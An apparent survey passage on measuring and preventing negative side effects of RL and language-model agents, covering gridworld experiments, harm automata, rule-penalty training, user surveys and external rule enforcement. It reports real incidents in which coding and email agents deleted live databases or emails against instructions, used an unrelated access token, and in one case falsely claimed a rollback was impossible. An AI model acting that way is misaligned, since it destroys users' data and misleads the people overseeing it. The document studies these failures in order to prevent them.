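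Attainable utility reduced side effects in all four tasks but was far from eliminating them. The agent worked well with a final penalty strength of 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values. Extra auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in small gridworlds, but Turner and colleagues were surprised to find no such pattern here. In the main comparison, they trained and evaluated each agent on the same eight boards. When they trained on more boards, side effects tended to increase, though even the worst version with the penalty caused fewer than PPO did.

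In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh used SafeLife to test whether agents with no penalty for side effects do less damage as they get better at the task. They ran the board the agent left behind and a board on which it had never acted for another 1,000 steps, then scored damage by comparing the two. An agent that destroys four of seven green cells scores 4/7.

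Deep Q-networks, a learning algorithm, passed 4 per cent of its tasks after 5 million training steps and 30 per cent after 30 million. Its side-effect score hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.25. PPO's score fell from 0.32 to 0.24 between 5 and 10 million steps and then stayed level. PPO did the most damage in episodes where it earned a middling reward. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agent only partly knew what to do in these episodes.

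Researchers still use these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines the stepwise baseline with learned value estimates and averages only the losses. Recent work on safe learning also often uses no memory. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns from stored records and assumes that a step's safety cost depends only on the next state.

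### Harm that depends on the whole trip

In all these tests, the damage remains at the end of the run. Burden and colleagues point out that a penalty on irreversible effects may let an agent repeat reversible harms indefinitely. The splashed pedestrians, for example, dry off, and the car can still reach every place it could reach before, so a reachability penalty doesn't count the splashing.

Srivastava and colleagues (2023) tested an agent with memory on harms of this kind in two 15-by-15 grid worlds. In one, the agent pushes a box to a goal across a floor partly covered by a rug. Dirtying between 1 and 25 per cent of the rug is mild harm, and dirtying more is severe. The agent can avoid harm by wrapping the box, which counts as five moves. In the other, a car drives to a goal. Driving fast through puddles with nobody nearby is mild harm if it makes up more than 25 per cent of the route.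 Splashing pedestrians is severe harm.

The agent has to infer these rules from example trips labelled as harmless, mild or severe. It does this by learning a finite state controller, an automaton whose transitions can be random. At each step, the controller receives a few yes-or-no features, such as "puddle with pedestrians" and "high speed", and moves to another node. When the trip ends, it predicts the level of harm.

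The examples do not show which node the controller should occupy at each step. The learning algorithm, expectation-maximization, therefore alternates between estimating how likely each node was at each step under the current probabilities and adjusting those probabilities to make the recorded labels more likely. The researchers used 75 trips for training and 305 for testing in the box world, and 300 and 1,155 in the driving world.

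| Nodes in the controller | Accuracy, box and rug | Accuracy, car and puddles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The count includes a start node and an end node, so a four-node controller has only two nodes for the trip. This table is the experiment's clearest evidence that memory helps, because the features stay the same and only the number of nodes changes. Adding a ninth node brought no improvement. No finite controller can track a 25 per cent share exactly on trips of every length, so some error is expected in the driving world.

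Srivastava and colleagues supplied both the features and the harm labels. The controller learned how to combine the features, but it could not have learned that puddles matter without a "puddle" feature.

### Planning with the learned controller

The next step joins the controller to the world as in the product construction, so that the agent's policy can depend on the controller's node. The planner then solves a linear program. Its unknowns are the numbers y(u, s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s while the controller is at node u. The program maximizes the task reward

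Σ r(s, a) × y(u, s, a)

subject to three kinds of constraint. The visits to each pair of node and state must equal those that start there plus the discounted number that arrive from elsewhere. The expected frequency of each kind of harm c, as the controller predicts it, must not exceed a limit α_c. And the total reward must not fall short of the best possible by more than ζ, which the researchers call the slack. The policy follows from the solution: at node u in state s, the agent takes action a with probability y(u, s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions there.

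They set the limits on mild and severe harm to zero and ran each policy 10,000 times. For comparison, they used an earlier method that attaches harm to single state-action pairs, including a version with a perfect model of that harm. They also tested both methods on simpler, Markovian versions of the two worlds, in which any push across the rug or any fast drive through a puddle counts as harm. The table gives the share of runs with harm:

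| Method | Any push over the rug | More than 25% of the rug dirtied | Any fast drive through a puddle | Pedestrians splashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for the task alone | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| State-action method, perfect model, 20 or 25% slack | 97% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Controller, 15% slack | no solution | no solution | 0.05% | 0 |
| Controller, 20 or 25% slack | 0 | 0 | 0.05% | 0 |

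With a learned model instead of a perfect one, the state-action method still caused severe harm in 94 to 95 per cent of box runs and 94 to 99 per cent of driving runs. (For the perfect model at 15 per cent slack, the published box results list 95 per cent mild and 2 per cent severe harm, apparently because the two figures changed places.)

### How much of the gain came from memory

The state-action method failed mostly because of how it distributes the slack. Its lack of memory is not the main reason for the difference between 95 per cent and 0, since it failed just as badly on the Markovian versions, which don't require memory.

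Srivastava and colleagues show this with a tiny box world where wrapping the box requires 5 units of slack and the total slack ζ is also 5. The older method divides the slack among the states, allowing each (1 − γ)ζ, or 0.05 when γ = 0.99. Wrapping the box exceeds this limit in every state, so the agent never wraps it, even with a perfect model of the harm. The linear program lets the agent use all the slack in one state, and its agent wraps the box.

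Memory does not explain the lack of a solution at 15 per cent slack either, since it occurred in both versions of the box world. The agent could not avoid or protect the rug without giving up more than the slack allowed.

The zero limits make the test even less demanding. If even mild harm is unacceptable, the agent may not dirty 1 per cent of the rug, so it has almost nothing to count. A designer could get the same result by forbidding the agent to push any unwrapped box across the rug, if the state records whether each box is wrapped. Similarly, a ban on speeding through puddles near pedestrians depends only on the present step. Memory could still help the car use its permission to splash through puddles on up to a quarter of the route, but we cannot tell from the frequency of harm whether it did.

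The accuracy table shows that memory improves the prediction of harm. The planning results show that the complete method works in these two worlds, but they don't show how much of that success comes from memory. Measuring this would require running the same linear program with and without the controller, under limits that allow mild harm but forbid severe harm.

### Automata as constraints on learning

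The planner in those experiments knew the transition probabilities. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, studied robots that must learn how the world responds while obeying a temporal-logic formula. A program first translates the formula into an automaton, then identifies which conditions would make failure certain and which subgoals would bring progress in each automaton state.

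For each action, the robot then learns to estimate the expected task reward and the lowest level of safety at any later point, where a negative number means a violation. It picks the action with the highest expected reward among those it expects to stay safe. Because both estimates depend on the automaton state, an action can be permitted at one stage of the task and ruled out at another.

The researchers simulated three robots: a point moving on a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. Each had five tasks. They compared their algorithm with a reward machine that ends the run after a violation, and with the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. Training lasted 5 million steps, or 5 million per subgoal for the Logical Options Framework. The table gives success rates for the point, the quadcopter and the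 walker, in that order:

| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in a fixed order | 84, 100, 99% | 99, 99, 91% | 0, 0, 1% |
| Two goals in either order | 99, 93, 99% | 100, 93, 76% | 61, 0, 3% |
| One goal, never entering a region | 100, 95, 85% | 0, 15, 9% | 4, 3, 4% |
| Two goals, staying out of a region until the first | 60, 98, 88% | 0, 0, 0% | 3, 0, 0% |
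| Two goals in an endless loop, never entering a region | 63, 83, 78% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% |

Only the fourth task has a history-based ban. The robot may enter the region only after reaching the first goal. In the third and fifth tasks, the ban is state-based, and the automaton tracks only the goals.

These are success rates, and a robot can fail either by entering the region or by never reaching the goal. The researchers do not report violations separately. The Logical Options Framework did well except when a task included a ban, which suggests that its penalty of 1,000 was a poor way to enforce one. The reward machine mostly failed even without a ban, so its results are weak evidence about safety.

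The point robot's 60 per cent on the fourth task is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8. Three runs at 100 per cent and two at 0 would produce these figures, so the algorithm probably learned the task completely in some runs and not at all in the others.

The comparison shows that how a learner uses an automaton matters a great deal, but it does not measure the value of having one, because all three methods do. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest future safety level with the usual discounted sum of violations, success on the tasks with bans fell from 75 to 5 per cent. To predict the sum, the robot has to estimate how many violations will follow and when, although a hard ban only requires it to know whether there will be any.

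They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a cabinet in sequence without touching the wall or table, another state-based prohibition. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on a real arm.

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton to compare pairs of runs. The run that completes more subgoals in the right order ranks higher, and the distance to the next subgoal breaks ties. A network then learns a reward that reproduces the ranking, so nobody has to assign points to each subgoal. The method was tested in six simulated environments, including a warehouse where a robot has to fetch a scanner, scan a zone and deliver an item. Agents trained this way often earned more reward per step than agents with a reward machine or a hand-written reward.

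All six tasks concern the order of subgoals, and Alinejad and colleagues report no violations of a ban. They rank runs by subgoals, so a run that breaks a vase scores the same as one that doesn't, unless the breakage affects the subgoals or the distance. A designer could rank every run that reaches a "violated" state below the rest, but they did not test this.

### Penalizing the steps of a language-model agent

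Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, report violation counts for language-model agents that they trained on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The agents had rules such as "do not repeat a request that was just refused" and "read before you change anything". A program checks each action against the current state and applies a penalty if the action breaks a rule. The rule about refusals depends on what happened earlier, so the state has to include a record of the refusal.

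Agents rewarded only for completing the task broke rules in nearly every episode. Those that also received the penalties avoided violations in nearly all episodes and still completed most of the tasks. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four attempts all fail, each scores 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. If one of them also incurs a penalty of 1 for a violation, the average is −0.25. That attempt is then 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above, so the agent learns to avoid the violation before it has ever completed the task.

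The same calculation favours an agent that does nothing. When Li and Shi trained with penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every run. To prevent this, they kept the task reward, gave a small reward for following a rule, and began with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Without the rule-following reward and the demonstrations, the results were unreliable.

On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out with real shell commands, the penalties reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The penalized agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so inactivity does not explain the reduction. The 4-billion-parameter model solved about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalties, which gives little evidence about whether they hinder a capable agent. The harmful actions were commands such as deleting a whole directory, which a program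 can recognize without memory of earlier steps.

### What small worlds can show

In a simulator, researchers can change one part of a penalty and keep everything else fixed. They can also rerun the world without the agent, as the SafeLife score requires, which is impossible in a real street or office. This makes small simulated worlds good for finding faults in a definition. With relative reachability, for example, the agent took the sushi under the starting-state baseline but left it alone under the other two baselines. The fault therefore lay in the choice of baseline, and a larger environment would not remove it.

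Passing such a test is weaker evidence. Every world here contains a hazard that its designers had already thought of, while people often discover real side effects only after deployment. Methods that are exact on a small board may also have to rely on rough estimates elsewhere, and the three-box puzzle was already large enough to show the difference.

Small worlds also cannot show how often side effects occur in practice. An unpenalized agent breaks the vase in every episode because the designer placed the vase on the shortest path. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses simulated office software, which is closer to the work agents now do. Across 201 tasks and 11 leading language models, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions carried the highest risk, but the rate still averaged 8.4 per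 cent on tasks with clear instructions, where the trap lay in the structure of the task. These rates also depend on which tasks the designers chose and how many traps they set.

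## Evidence from users and from deployed agents

Researchers chose every hazard in those experiments. *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, 2021) surveyed ordinary users to find out which side effects they mind. The main evidence of what deployed agents damage comes from incident reports.

### What users said they would tolerate

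The survey covered a household robot that sprays water on the wall when it cleans the floor, and a self-driving car that jolts its passengers by driving fast through potholes and braking hard at stop signs.

For *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They invited 300 to the main survey, all over 30 because older participants are less likely to game a survey. After discarding incomplete and very hasty responses, they had 180 responses for each product.

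About 77 per cent of respondents were willing to tolerate the wet wall, 88 per cent the bumpy ride and 57 per cent the hard braking. The sampling error is about 5 percentage points for the bumpy ride and 7 for the braking, so respondents clearly minded the braking more than the bumpy ride.

The survey also asked whether side effects affect trust in the system (Saisubramanian, 2021, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*). About half of respondents said the side effect didn't affect their trust, both for the robot and for the car. Another 34 per cent for the robot and 43 per cent for the car said it did if the system failed to adapt over time. The third possible answer was that the respondent didn't trust the system to be capable.

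Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* treats severity, reversibility and frequency as separate properties of a side effect, but the survey compared only severity. Its reported questions did not cover whether people would accept a bumpy ride once a month but not every day, so it did not test whether tolerance depends on frequency, which would be a history-based concern.

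The second answer about trust comes closest, but it is ambiguous: someone who chose it may mind the tenth bumpy ride more than the first, or may accept any number of them from a car that is visibly improving. The puddle example of Srivastava and colleagues plausibly assumes an owner who tolerates occasional but not constant splashing, though the survey neither supports nor contradicts this. The formal definition by Saisubramanian and colleagues can represent such an owner, because it lets the penalty depend on the whole trajectory and on the user's tolerance.

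The survey also does not cover irreversible change, since the wet wall and the jerk are both temporary. Respondents judged descriptions of products they had not used. Many were happy to solve the problem without any rule for the agent, with 74 per cent willing to put a protective sheet on the surface and about two thirds of those willing to pay 10 dollars for it.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, and that it wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and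 recovered his data.

The second case happened on 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*) at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and one call deleted both. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

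Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the same deletion made through its API took effect immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and eventually recovered all the data.

In the third case, from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive, but not to act until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. In a post quoted by Willison, she explains that the real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the agent's transcript, which removed her instruction.

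The table gives one ban of each kind for each case, whether it would have covered the deletion, and what information it needed:

| Case | Ban on states | Ban on paths | Ban on losing the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | "The records exist": yes. Needs the contents of the database | "No changes during a freeze": yes. Needs to know whether a freeze is in force | No, because a rollback was possible. Needs the available checkpoints |
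| PocketOS | "The live volume exists": yes. Needs to know which volume is live | "Delete only what the user asked you to delete": yes. Needs the user's requests | Yes for the customer, no for Railway. Needs all the backups and who can use them |
| Inbox | "No email is missing": yes, but it also forbids deletions that Yue approves | "No deletion before approval": yes. Needs a record of the approval | Depends on whether the mail service keeps deleted messages |

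The path bans apply to all three cases, and users or developers had already stated two of them. At PocketOS, the agent's instructions included nearly the same rule, forbidding destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. The agents had instructions, but nothing outside the model enforced them. None of the deletions happened because the ban was too hard to express.

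The last column is the hardest to fill in. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described rollbacks, including of database changes, so the agent's claim was not reliable evidence of which states were still reachable. A rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint.

At Railway, whether a deletion could be undone depended on how it was made. Another customer's volume disappeared eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that these were very different scenarios, because Railway's safeguards applied to the deletion of a whole volume.

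Crane also published the agent's explanation. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, since the model wrote it afterwards in answer to Crane's question. But the agent's account is consistent with the command, which identified the volume only by a code that doesn't show whether the volume is live.

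### What collections of incidents add

Three cases show that such failures happen, but not which kinds recur. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and most harm came from the agents' own decisions rather than from attackers. In 27 of the 199 incidents, the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required. In another 25, it acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment or recipient. A rule about asking first addresses the missing confirmations, but preventing the wrong-target cases requires facts about the outside world.

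*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Overwriting and other writes account for 44 per cent and deletion for 39 per cent. A rule that every file must still exist would miss a file the agent has filled with placeholder text, so the rule has to cover the contents as well. Among the reports that make clear whether the owner could recover the data, 40 per cent describe total or partial loss.

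That figure probably overstates how often damage is permanent, because people have more reason to report a loss they cannot repair. None of these collections includes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate per run. They are also likely to miss harm that builds up gradually, such as an agent sending slightly too many reminders, because there may be no single event to report, as there is when an agent deletes a database. The scarcity of such harm in the collections is therefore poor evidence that counting bans are unimportant.

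Across 487 records, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates events that caused harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. It treats the Replit deletion as real data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) notes that public reports often leave out the exact prompts, so it does not try to infer what users intended. This is a serious gap for history-based prohibitions, because without the prompts nobody can tell whether the user had approved a deletion.

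### The transcript as memory

At each step, a language model's input is the transcript, which contains the user's instructions and the agent's earlier tool calls and their results. The transcript records whether the agent has already asked about a file or opened an account, so a prohibition that depends on past actions becomes a condition on the model's current input. The transcript doesn't contain the files, accounts or people themselves, only what earlier tool calls returned, and a colleague may have changed a file since then. This is almost the reverse of the robot in the corridor, whose state recorded the vase but not the number of visits.

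The agent can look again, but it often has no sign that it should. In 68 per cent of the file-damage reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 10 per cent of the reports that cover whether the user noticed the damage, the user realized only later.

The transcript is also a less reliable memory than an automaton. Models can process only a limited amount of text, so when a transcript grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that use it. A summary may leave out the approval, the rule or both, whereas an automaton for "no deletion before approval" always keeps the one bit that the rule needs.

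*Governance Decay* (2026) tested how compaction affects prohibitions, using seven model families and four compaction methods. Agents that reliably refused a forbidden action while the rule was in the transcript took that action after a summary dropped the rule. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. According to the paper, many of the user's instructions in real sessions exist only in the transcript.

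The consequences depend on what the summary leaves out. If it omits Yue's approval but keeps her rule, the agent only asks again, but if it omits the rule, the agent may delete without asking. If an agent is allowed to open an account only once, a summary that keeps this rule but omits the first visit can lead the agent to open the account again.

### Rules outside the model

A separate program can store the rules and whatever memory they need, so that compaction doesn't affect them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other triggers are a change of state and the end of the task. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action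 or make the model reconsider.

Under the formal definitions, a check can use the user's request and the whole trajectory, but a check on a state change needs only the present state, and a check before an action needs only the state and that action. The published examples are Markov conditions, such as whether a command is destructive or an object is fragile. A designer can still enforce "ask before deleting", because checks are ordinary program functions that receive the trajectory, but must write the code to search through past actions.

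Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories because the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. In the other categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. The agent ran nothing in response to the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the experiment did not test the rule most relevant to the three deletions.

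In a simulated household, the rules stopped the agent from carrying out any dangerous tasks, where before it had carried out up to 79 per cent of those in a category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 per cent. With rules in place, a simulated car obeyed traffic laws in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them or got stuck. The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for code from a tenth of the examples, and these caught 87 per cent of the remaining risky programs, though some protected only the files named in the examples.

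The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* has built-in terms for the order of actions, such as "before" and "after". It can also query the tools' current state, because a record of calls does not always contain the facts it needs. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent must identify the customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The record of calls shows whether the agent looked up the customer. The system calls a read-only function, supplied by the tool's developer, to find out who owns the order.

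In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules 77.4 per cent of the time without this system and 100 per cent with it. The share of tasks it completed while complying rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. Open-weight models complied 38 per cent of the time on average without any guard, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with this system. The system scored 100 per cent because it blocks every call that would break a formal rule, so the result depends on the rules matching what the owner wants and on the functions returning correct facts.

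To follow a rule against irreversible deletion, the PocketOS agent would have needed a function that reports whether anyone can restore a given volume. Railway instead changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, so that the customer can undo it.
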